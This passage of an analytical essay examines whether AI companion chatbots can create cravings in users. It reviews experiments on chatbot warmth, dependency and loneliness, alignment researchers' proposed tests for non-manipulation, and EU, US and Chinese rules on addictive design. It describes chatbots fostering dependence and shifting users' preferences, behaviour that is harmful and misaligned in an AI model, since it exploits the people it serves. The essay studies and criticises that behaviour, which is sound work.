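Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closest to testing for the dealer's effect. They examined whether a chatbot could make people want it more while liking it less, as happens with some drugs. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers made the chatbot warmer or colder by altering the language model's internal activity, which let them set the strength precisely. The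 warmest version joked, confided in users and behaved as if it cared about them, while the coldest was formal and distant. Each participant used the same one of five versions throughout. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either their emotional lives or British politics.

At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired a little of the warm versions and grown used to the cold ones. The researchers measured wanting mainly by asking participants each week how sad they were that their conversations had finished. Users of the warm versions were 6 points sadder on average, and their sadness rose slightly faster over the month. At the end they were also 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for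 their initial answers. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session and answered the same question a month later, and the chatbot's warmth made no significant difference to their answers.

The result about future companionship is the best evidence so far that a chatbot can change what people are motivated to do. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions and measured them beforehand. The effect appeared only after repeated exposure, as it would in the drug-dealer case. However, participants were only predicting their own behaviour, and the average effect was modest.

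The sadness measure is weaker because people can be sad that a holiday is over without craving another, and most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. A question about wishing to talk to the chatbot between sessions seems closer to wanting, but Kirk and colleagues combined it with questions about using the chatbot's advice. On the combined measure, the warm versions led by less than 3 points, and emotional conversations led political ones by almost 9.

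Liking and wanting also separated less than in Wyvell's rats. Even at the end, people with warm chatbots found them somewhat more engaging than people with cold chatbots found theirs, so their greater attachment could partly reflect greater enjoyment.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted individuals by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
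| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers regard the 23 percent of participants who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency. But wanting rose in 68 percent of participants and liking fell in 41 percent, so if the two had been unrelated, about 28 percent would have shown both by chance (0.682 × 0.411 = 0.28). The actual figure is lower, which means that liking and wanting tended to move together. Comparing versions of the chatbot is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed the pattern. When the warm chatbot also discussed emotional matters, the researchers estimated one extra person in every 11, compared with cold chatbots that discussed politics.

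Users of the warm versions also changed their beliefs, moving 14 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool and 5 points towards believing that AI systems really are conscious. Someone who wants to return to the chatbot because they believe it is a conscious friend may lose interest on learning that it is neither. Their desire would then be at least partly derived, and the chatbot would have acted more like the man who sends drivers to Minsk. Kirk and colleagues explained the research to participants at the end, but they took the last measurements of the four-week study on the day access stopped, so we don't know whether the desire survived the explanation or the separation.

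To check what people said against what they did, the researchers announced that they were shutting down the servers and offered participants a chance to say goodbye. Although this took extra time without extra pay, 44 percent accepted. People in the month-long study were about twice as likely to accept as those in the single-session study, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two studies. Users of the coldest version also said goodbye fairly often, and the warm and cold groups didn't differ significantly. Saying goodbye may show attachment, but it may also be politeness, as De Freitas and colleagues found.

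A smaller trial suggests that companions may not be especially habit-forming. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks after the study ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. With so few people, the trial doesn't show that companions are harmless, but it does illustrate that people can return to an app every day without an emotional bond or anything that most people would call manipulation.

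### Loneliness as a rival explanation

Surveys often find that heavy users of companion apps are lonely. The apps may have made them lonely, or lonely people may be more likely to download them. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites research finding that loneliness leads people to companion apps and that continued use can then isolate them further. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), a four-week randomised experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI found that people who began with more trust in the chatbot and felt more drawn to it became more dependent, although the type of conversation and the chatbot's voice also had an influence.

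Following people for longer helps only if they stay in the study. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a popular companion app, and contacted them again about a year later, but only 439 answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for the missing people statistically, though no correction can fully make up for losing almost two-thirds of a sample. People who kept using chatbots for companionship tended to have lower well-being, apparently because they spent less time with other people. Of the 439, 108 (about a quarter) had stopped using chatbots altogether. That would be surprising if companions had given most users a lasting craving, although people can quit things they crave, such as cigarettes.

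Experiments that take AI away better separate cause from effect. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), people who stopped using AI became less lonely than a control group. Those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer improved more, while usual daily time with AI made no difference. The researchers suggest that AI gradually becomes part of people's routines. That is plausible, but people chose when to open their accounts, and early users may differ in other ways.

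If existing loneliness explained everything, we would not expect taking AI away to relieve it, so the main result makes that explanation harder to believe. The result also suggests that a chatbot could create a desire indirectly. If using a chatbot keeps Ana away from her friends, she may become lonelier and turn to the chatbot for company. Her desire for the chatbot would come from an ordinary desire for company, which the chatbot had left unsatisfied. An evening with her sister might change this, but correcting her beliefs might not, since the chatbot really would relieve her loneliness for an hour.

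*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared existing dependence scales with young adults' own accounts of how dependent they were on AI, and found that the two often didn't match, especially on time spent. On average, participants disagreed with the statements meant to measure dependence. Someone who uses a chatbot all day for work may score as a heavy user without craving it, and a person may find it very hard to give up a companion app they open for only ten minutes a night.

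### A study that could detect an installed desire

Each of these studies has some of the features a convincing test would need, and a single study could combine them. Kirk and colleagues assigned chatbots at random and asked participants about future companionship beforehand. Allcott and colleagues followed people after an incentive ended. The three trials of hidden aims included a debriefing that could have served as a correction.

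Suppose researchers recruit people who have never used a companion app and record how lonely they are. For six weeks, one group uses a companion trained to bring people back, and a second uses the same companion without that training. A third group uses a plain sleep-tracking app, and the researchers show them early evidence that it improves sleep. This group is meant to resemble Ana in the adviser example, who wants something because of what she believes about it.

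Researchers message participants at random moments during the day to ask how much they want to use the app right then. Occasionally they also offer participants money to skip a session, and the sum participants accept is a second measure of how much they want to use it. Participants separately rate how much they enjoyed their last session, what they think the app does for them, and whether they are glad that they want to use it. Without these separate ratings, a high price for skipping a session could reflect enjoyment or a belief about the app's benefits just as easily as a craving.

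After six weeks, the researchers give accurate information to a randomly chosen half of each group. They tell the companion users that the companion does not understand or miss them and, where it is true, that its makers trained it to bring them back. They tell the third group that larger studies found no effect on sleep. Everyone then loses access for two months. At the end of the two months, the researchers show them the app's icon and ask again how much they want to use it.

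| What explains people's interest in the trained companion | More wanting than with the untrained companion? | Effect of accurate information | After two months without access |
|---|---|---|---|
| They were lonely beforehand | No, because both groups contain similar people | Little | No difference between groups |
| They have a belief about what it offers | Yes | Wanting falls | Wanting stays low in those who were corrected |
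| They enjoy it more | Yes, and more liking to match | Little | Wanting depends on how much they enjoyed it |
| It has installed a desire | Yes, beyond what liking explains | Little | Wanting returns when they see the icon |

The sleep-tracking group is necessary because a correction should do very little if the desire was installed, but also if the correction was badly written. If the information reduces wanting in that group but not among users of the trained companion, poor communication becomes a less likely explanation. The results could still mislead if the companion had given people vague beliefs that a plain statement would not correct. To detect loneliness that the companion itself had caused, the researchers could also offer some participants regular company and see whether they lost interest in the companion.

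The study would have to be large. Shen and colleagues found an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size between two groups, researchers would need about 400 people in each. To detect a difference of that size in how two groups respond to correction, they would need about 800 in each half of each group, or 3,200 people before adding the third group. They would have to recruit still more to allow for dropouts, which could also bias the result if the people with the strongest cravings refused to give up the app.

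More seriously, a successful experiment would leave some people with a desire they never asked for. Participants could consent to the risk, but Ana also consented to it in the open offer. Researchers could keep the exposure short, exclude vulnerable people and stop early if anyone became distressed, though these precautions would make a strong effect less likely. They could also study people who already use such apps and remove access at random, which is safer but shows only whether a desire lasts, not what created it.

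Companies could supply some of the missing evidence without exposing anyone to a new risk. When they test two versions of an app on randomly chosen users, they already have comparison groups, so they could also ask those users what they want and follow up with those who leave. In their policy brief, Allcott and colleagues call for giving researchers access to platforms' data, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a feature is addictive or simply engaging.

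## Tests for acceptable influence in AI design and in law

A company that could measure exactly how its chatbot changed what people wanted would still have to decide which changes to allow. AI researchers have proposed several tests for this, and lawmakers have written rules. To compare them, suppose an AI system plays both the adviser and the four versions of the dealer in Ana's story.

In May 2026, Steven Byrnes reviewed many of these tests in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He was looking for what some alignment researchers call a "True Name", a definition precise enough that a very capable system trying hard to satisfy it would still do what people meant. His current guess is that manipulation has no such definition, or at least none that would help in building safe AI.

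### Comparing Ana with how she would otherwise have been

Max Harms proposed in 2024 that an AI should compare a person's values after it acts with what they would have been if it had done nothing, and count any difference against the action. He offered this only as a stopgap. He didn't know how to define the difference between good counsel and manipulation, so his rule discourages both, and he admitted that it would discourage even a talk about the history of philosophy.

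The AI dealer fails this test whenever it creates Ana's craving, because she would not have had it otherwise. Byrnes objected that the adviser would fail too, since plain facts can also change what people want. Harms replied in the comments with the distinction between plans and values described earlier. Under that distinction, only a change in what people want for its own sake would count, so the adviser passes, because Ana minds migraines as much as before. Byrnes then added a note that he might have overstated the objection. He still can't use the test, because he doesn't know how to give an AI a goal that depends on such an abstract distinction.

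The reply deals with the adviser case, but the choice of baseline causes another problem. Suppose a human dealer is already giving Ana free samples, and she will have a craving by Thursday if the AI does nothing. An AI that warns her off moves her values away from the baseline, so the test penalises it. Harms would also let an AI tell someone a story that changes their values if this brings them closer to the values they would have had without the AI. Taken literally, this would allow the AI to steer Ana back towards the dealer if it had accidentally distracted her from him. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate for addiction, where preserving someone's agency may require intervening.

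Byrnes also considers comparing Ana with an imaginary copy of herself who has unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. Under this test, an AI manipulates Ana if it pushes her away from the copy's conclusions and counsels her if it pushes her towards them. The adviser passes if the copy would want the medicine, and the dealer fails if, as seems likely, the copy would not want a craving. Byrnes thinks the idea is worth considering but has several doubts. The copy might go mad or settle on false beliefs, and an AI that thought it knew Ana's final conclusions might not let her correct it today. The test also ignores the AI's methods. If Ana's copy would conclude that enjoying study is good, an AI that secretly drugged her into enjoying it would count as a counsellor.

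A commenter describes a more elaborate version, which he tentatively attributes to the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation. The AI considers every action open to it and the future Ana that each would produce. It acts only if these future Anas, who can all ask it for honest answers, approve on the whole. Suppose it has ten equally weighted options and one of them would make Ana a contented addict. The addict would approve, but the other nine would learn what had happened to her and object. This stops the dealer from manufacturing the approval he needs. But the result depends heavily on the weights. If eight of the ten options led to contented addiction, the addicts' approval would outweigh the other two Anas' objections.

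### Not aiming at what people end up wanting

Another proposal is that an AI should give people relevant information without trying to bring about any particular desire. The dealer fails this test in all three versions where he creates the craving, because he chooses the doses to produce it. The video app described earlier arguably fails too, since its training selected recommendations for their effect on what people want, though nobody planned that effect. The adviser passes if she would give Ana the same facts whatever Ana was going to conclude, but fails if the clinic pays her for each patient and she chooses her words to bring Ana in. The dealer who sells to Ana when she is already addicted passes, because he isn't trying to create her craving.

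Byrnes likes this test better than most but thinks it would make AI bad at explaining things. He wants future systems to discover important truths, especially about AI safety, and to explain them as a "disagreeable nerd" would, noticing where people are confused and looking for a clearer explanation. A system can't do that without caring what its listeners end up believing, and what people believe affects what they want.

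One commenter suggests that the AI could try to help people fully understand the evidence without steering them toward any conclusion. The adviser would make sure Ana understood how often the medicine works, then leave the decision to her. This seems the most practical version of the test, since one can check whether Ana understands a fact without considering what she decides. But someone has to choose which facts she needs to understand, and an AI could influence her decision by choosing them selectively. Another commenter points out that a sincere conspiracy theorist also wants people to understand the evidence, and may feel no different from Byrnes's nerd.

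### Asking how people want to change

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish meta-preferences from preference-change preferences. Meta-preferences, like Frankfurt's second-order desires, are about which preferences one has, such as Ana's wish that she enjoyed studying. Preference-change preferences are about how one comes to have one's preferences. A colleague who secretly drugs Ana into enjoying her studies satisfies her meta-preference but probably violates her preference about how she changes. Franklin and colleagues consider manipulating people's preferences and inducing addiction unacceptable, but learning and deliberately shaping one's own character acceptable.

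They draw partly on the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that subliminal influence interferes with autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. That explains what is wrong with the secret dose but not with the open offer, since Ana knows exactly where her craving came from. Her preferences about the process may also conflict. She might dislike the idea of acquiring desires from drugs and still accept this particular offer, and the test doesn't settle which preference should take priority.

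Nora Ammann, who also works on AI alignment, asks instead how much people themselves determine a change in their values and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. She judges whether a change is legitimate by how it comes about, regardless of the resulting values. In her examples, Daniel suspects he is missing something in jazz, goes to concerts for weeks and slowly comes to love it. Elsa joins a cult that uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love jazz. Finley becomes obsessed with jazz because a recommendation algorithm keeps showing him videos about it. Ammann considers this last case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

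The open offer resembles Elsa's case. Ammann allows that Elsa may have chosen her first meetings with the cult freely, as Ana chose her first dose, but both then lose much of their ability to turn back. The adviser, by contrast, leaves Ana free to change her mind at every stage. Some good changes are also hard to stop halfway, as the mother's love for her newborn shows, and this is a problem for Ammann's criterion. A commenter compared such changes to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping in the middle is dangerous. Ammann accepted that her criterion would sometimes rule out changes that people would have been glad of, but thought that giving it up risked much worse outcomes.

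In the comments on Byrnes's post, someone else defines legitimacy using a principle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. People who trust their future judgment should let it guide them now. If Ana learns that she will later give some claim a probability of r, she should give it that probability already:

P_now(claim | P_later(claim) = r) = r

The principle has exceptions. For example, people don't defer to the opinions they will have when drunk. The commenter calls a change legitimate if the principle holds for it, and says that many people expect they would enjoy heroin and want more, but avoid it because they regard the desire it would give them as illegitimate.

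This test separates the adviser from the dealer well. If a reliable friend tells Ana on Monday that by Thursday she will want the medicine because she will have seen the evidence for it, she has some reason to want it already. If the friend says that she will want the drug because a dealer will have hooked her, she has no more reason to want it than before, and a good reason to avoid the dealer. The open offer fails the test too, because Ana can accept the risk of a craving without trusting the craving. But the test relies on people trusting the right influences, and Elsa might have trusted her cult.

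### Keeping options open

Mitelut and colleagues propose that an AI should protect people's future ability to choose and achieve worthwhile goals. They define a person's agency at a given time as the sum of the values of the goals available to them, counting only goals that promote well-being:

F = f(g1) + f(g2) + … + f(gk)

The function f reflects how much a goal would contribute to the person's long-term well-being and how able they are to achieve it. If the AI only maximised the sum of these values, a large gain in one goal could outweigh the complete loss of another. Mitelut and colleagues therefore multiply the new value of any goal that has lost value by a penalty factor, ζ. The AI then chooses the action that maximises this penalised sum plus the approval it expects from the person. In the full version, the sum includes the goals of everyone the action affects.

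Suppose that Ana has three such goals and that ζ is one half. The other numbers are invented too.

| | Course | Time with her sister | Health | Plain sum | Penalised sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody influences Ana | 10 | 6 | 8 | 24 | 24 |
| The adviser | 8 | 6 | 12 | 26 | 22 |
| The dealer | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 6 |

The dealer scores badly on both sums. The adviser raises the plain sum but lowers the penalised one, because Ana has spent her savings and will find it harder to take the course later. The AI might therefore not tell her about a medicine that would help her, unless it expected her approval to outweigh the penalty.

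The formula also fails in the case that motivated it. If an action destroys the course but raises Ana's health to 20, the plain sum is 0 + 6 + 20 = 26. The penalised sum is also 26, because halving the course's value of 0 still gives 0. Yet if the course only falls from 10 to 9.9, the penalty removes half of what remains. Subtracting an amount proportional to each loss would avoid both problems. A deeper limitation is that the formula measures what Ana can still do, not how she came to want it. It therefore penalises even a dealer who sells to someone already addicted, since he too takes her savings and her course, but it would also penalise an honest adviser whose advice led her to lose the same options.

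Mitelut and colleagues also simulated how options can disappear. A simulated person chose 10,000 times among four options with the same average reward, while random events raised or lowered the value of each option. Without an AI, the person kept choosing all four about equally often. The researchers then added a truthful AI that recommended whichever option it expected the person to value most. Each recommendation raised that option's value by only 1/200 the size of the random changes, but the person ended up choosing one option almost every time.

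Small nudges can have this effect because random changes partly cancel out. In a random walk with steps of size 1, the typical total change after 10,000 steps is about 100, the square root of the number of steps. Over the same number of steps, nudges of 0.005 in one direction add up to 50. An AI that knew only the person's starting values still narrowed their choices, but less. A hard limit on how far the AI could shift any value preserved the options much better. The simulated person earned more reward with the AI than without it, so a company that measured only satisfaction would have seen an improvement. The researchers assumed that recommendations raise the value of what they recommend, so the simulation shows what follows from such an effect, not how common it is.

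### Combining several limits

Kanwal and Tran's framework, Constructive Alignment, combines several of these ideas. The system tries to improve people's well-being subject to five constraints. It must not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values, or leave them too dissatisfied when they look back on what happened. It must keep its influence on their preferences within a limit, and must not increase the factual errors behind those preferences. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

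A skilful dealer could satisfy most of these tests. He tells Ana the truth, so he adds no factual errors. If his drug makes her glad of the craving and indifferent to the course, she has no inner conflict and no regrets, and the system has little doubt about what she wants. But he would still violate the limit on influence, which caps the distance at each step between her preferences and what they would have been under some baseline, as well as the sum of these distances over time.

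Even a small change in preferences eventually exceeds the second cap if it lasts. Suppose the total allowance is 20 and the craving puts Ana's preferences at a distance of 1 from the baseline every day. The dealer uses up the allowance in 20 days. A music teacher who gives her a mild, lasting taste for opera, at a distance of 0.1, uses it up in 200. Kanwal and Tran partly deal with this by letting the baseline vary, so that designers of an AI tutor might use a human tutor as the baseline. They acknowledge that choosing a baseline is a moral decision, and they leave open both that choice and the size of the allowances.

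The six individual tests give these results for Ana:

| Test | Adviser | Secret dose | Free sample | Open offer | Sale to someone already addicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the AI doing nothing | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Compare with long reflection | Passes | Fails | Fails | Probably fails | Unclear |
| Don't aim at what she ends up wanting | Passes, unless the clinic's fee guides her | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
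| Respect her preferences about how she changes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Depends which preference wins | Passes |
| Let her determine the change herself | Passes | Fails | Fails | Probably fails | Passes |
| Preserve her future agency | May fail | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

### Free will and the search for a definition

Byrnes thinks people rely on a mistaken picture of the mind when they tell the adviser from the dealer in cases like these. They intuitively treat a person's free will as something that causes actions but has no causes of its own. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, they trace the act back to Bob's will and say that Bob manipulated Ahmed. But Ahmed's deepest desires also have causes, such as his upbringing, biology and the people he has met. Byrnes fears that an AI that understood these causes well would find no uncaused will to respect,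 and would see people as systems that respond predictably to whatever it does.

He adds that the words people use for influence partly express whether they approve of it. They tend to call it "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't. *How to Win Friends and Influence People* might have sold less well if it had been presented as a guide to manipulating them. An AI could also call whatever it did counsel, and gradually shift people's standards until they agreed.

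One commenter replied that deception, at least, doesn't depend on an uncaused will. One party only has to give another false beliefs that lead them to serve the first party's aims. Much of the difference between Ana's adviser and her dealer doesn't depend on one either. Her desire for the medicine responds to evidence and her craving doesn't, even if both have causes from before she was born. Byrnes's argument is stronger against the hope of a complete definition, which would also have to settle cases such as Harms's stories about suffering pigs.

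John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in the comments that a robust idea of non-manipulation probably exists, because intelligent systems need one internally. If a mind solves problems by dividing them into smaller ones and giving each to a separate part, one part could often do its own job better by making the others pursue its goal instead of theirs. A mind in which this happened constantly could not carry out a complicated plan, so any general intelligence must have some way of preventing it. Wentworth admits that he can't tell from this argument what it is.

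Byrnes answered that human minds don't have such separate parts. Someone who needs to dry a wool sweater before going out remembers that they want to look nice, so they don't shrink it in a hot dryer. Wentworth replied that people do get absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Ana's craving suggests that any protection human minds have against this is far from perfect. The argument also may not extend from one mind to two people. The parts of a mind share a larger purpose, which gives a standard for judging when one has interfered with another, but Ana and the dealer share no such purpose.

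### What the EU AI Act prohibits

Lawmakers can leave hard cases to courts, so they need less precision than Byrnes does. Article 5 of the European Union's *AI Act* contains two prohibitions on manipulation, which have applied since February 2025. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published the same month, explain both but do not bind courts. The main prohibition applies only if four conditions all hold, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines in effect add a fifth, a causal link.

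| Condition | An app that gives Ana a craving |
|---|---|
| Someone markets, puts into service or uses an AI system | Holds for the company, but not for a human dealer with a drug |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Holds if it exploits a psychological weakness, even if Ana notices and can't resist |
| The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Holds if she would otherwise have gone to the course, but is harder to show if she knew the risk |
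| This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | One missed class is probably too little, while years of compulsive use may be enough |
| A plausible causal link connects the technique, the behaviour and the harm | The company could blame loneliness or habit |

The prohibition doesn't require intent. The European Parliament widened the original proposal to cover systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour. A company whose app learned by itself to create cravings could therefore be liable, unless the result was incidental and the company had taken appropriate steps to prevent it. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and regulators should consider how severe, lasting and widespread it is. The guidelines accept a music service that detects listeners' moods and chooses songs to match, as long as it doesn't play them too much depressing music.

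The open offer is a difficult case because Ana's first decision was well informed. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, propose that an informed decision requires comprehension, accurate information, an absence of manipulation, and an understanding of the AI's influence. Ana may meet the other conditions, but whether she was manipulated is the point in dispute. A regulator would do better to examine her decision on Thursday evening, when she understands the craving but can't easily resist it.

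The other prohibition covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which fits the sale to someone already addicted. It applies only to vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Loneliness is not on the list, and it is uncertain whether a court would treat addiction as a disability. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the main prohibition can cover the exploitation of other vulnerabilities, but only if all of its conditions are met.

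Under the European Union's *Recital 29* (2024), which accompanies the Act, the prohibitions should not affect lawful medical practices such as psychological treatment, for example when the patient explicitly consents. So a psychologist could use an AI system to help treat Ana if she agreed. The recital also doesn't treat legitimate advertising as harmful manipulation in itself. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added bans on AI systems that produce child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, but left the wording on manipulation unchanged.

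### Behaviour and preferences

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman criticise the Act for protecting people's behaviour but not their preferences. They were writing about a draft, but the final text still refers to behaviour. They argue that preferences and behaviour affect each other, and that an AI system might distort someone's preferences now in a way that leads to harmful behaviour much later. For example, an app could give Ana a taste for gambling this year, and she might lose her savings at an unrelated casino three years later. They want the Act to prohibit systems that purposefully and materially distort preferences.

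The guidelines partly do this by including subliminal techniques that affect how people form values and opinions. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that this criterion is very subjective. The conditions about behaviour and harm still apply, although regulators can act once harm is reasonably likely, even before Ana reaches the casino. The delay mainly makes it harder to prove what caused the loss. Directly prohibiting practices that distort preferences would remove some of that difficulty, but regulators would then have to distinguish distorting a preference from developing one, which the researchers' tests only partly manage to do.

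The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues for a right not to be manipulated in his book *Manipulation* (2025). He compares some manipulators to thieves, because they take people's time and money without real consent. He regards the right as a moral one first. A general legal right would be vague and might prohibit too much, so he wants lawmakers to start with particular practices, such as hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

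The scope of such a right would depend on how he defines manipulation. In the earlier work that Franklin, Ashton and colleagues cite, influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice, a description that fits the craving in the open offer. In the book, he treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, which covers the secret dose and the free sample but not a dealer who hides nothing.

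### Addictive design and companion chatbots

Some laws regulate particular designs and so don't need to define manipulation. In 2024, New York and California passed laws restricting "addictive feeds" for minors, which are roughly feeds that choose or rank posts using information about the user. Platforms need a parent's consent to show them to a child. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block most of California's law. Regulators don't have to prove that anyone developed a craving, which avoids the measurement problems described in the previous section. But the laws also cover personalised feeds that do no harm, and they don't protect an adult like Ana.

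Rules for companion chatbots have relied more on informing users. Since November 2025, New York has required companion apps to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a human. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires similar reminders for minors, along with suggestions to take a break. It also requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Reminders could weaken a desire that depends on believing the chatbot is a person, but would do little about an installed desire. An earlier draft of the California bill would have required companies to act against unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage heavier use, but legislators removed that requirement.

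Courts have approached the question through ordinary rules about negligence and defective products. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. It awarded her $6 million. A negligence claim doesn't require proof that anyone meant to addict the user, so it could cover an app that learned to create cravings by accident. In Florida, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. A judge allowed most of her claims to proceed in May 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was to blame.

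The European Union's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from deceiving or manipulating users through the design of their interfaces, and requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to users' well-being. In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive and broke this law, citing endless scrolling, videos that start automatically, notifications and personalised recommendations. In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft rules that would forbid providers of humanlike chatbots to make users' dependence a design goal. This ban comes closer than the other rules to prohibiting companies from creating desires in users, but a company could say that dependence was never its goal and that the chatbot had learned to produce it.

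If an AI system took the dealer's part with an adult, these rules would probably apply as follows.

| Rule | Secret dose | Free sample | Open offer | Sale to someone already addicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, manipulative techniques | Yes, if the harm is significant | Yes, if the harm is significant | Possibly, if she can't resist | Possibly |
| AI Act, exploiting vulnerabilities | Only if she belongs to a listed group | Only if she belongs to a listed group | Only if she belongs to a listed group | Only if addiction counts as a disability |
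| Sunstein's right, with manipulation as trickery | Yes | Yes | No | No, unless he also tricks her |
| American laws on addictive feeds | No, because she is an adult | No | No | No |
| Negligence and product liability | Yes, if she can prove harm | Yes, especially for the missing warning | Harder, because she had a warning | Possibly, if the design worsened her addiction |

Selling heroin is a crime in most countries even if the buyer is an adult who knows every risk, because legislators decided that warnings and consent were not enough for that drug. To treat an app the same way, they would need good evidence about which of its features create cravings, and how often.
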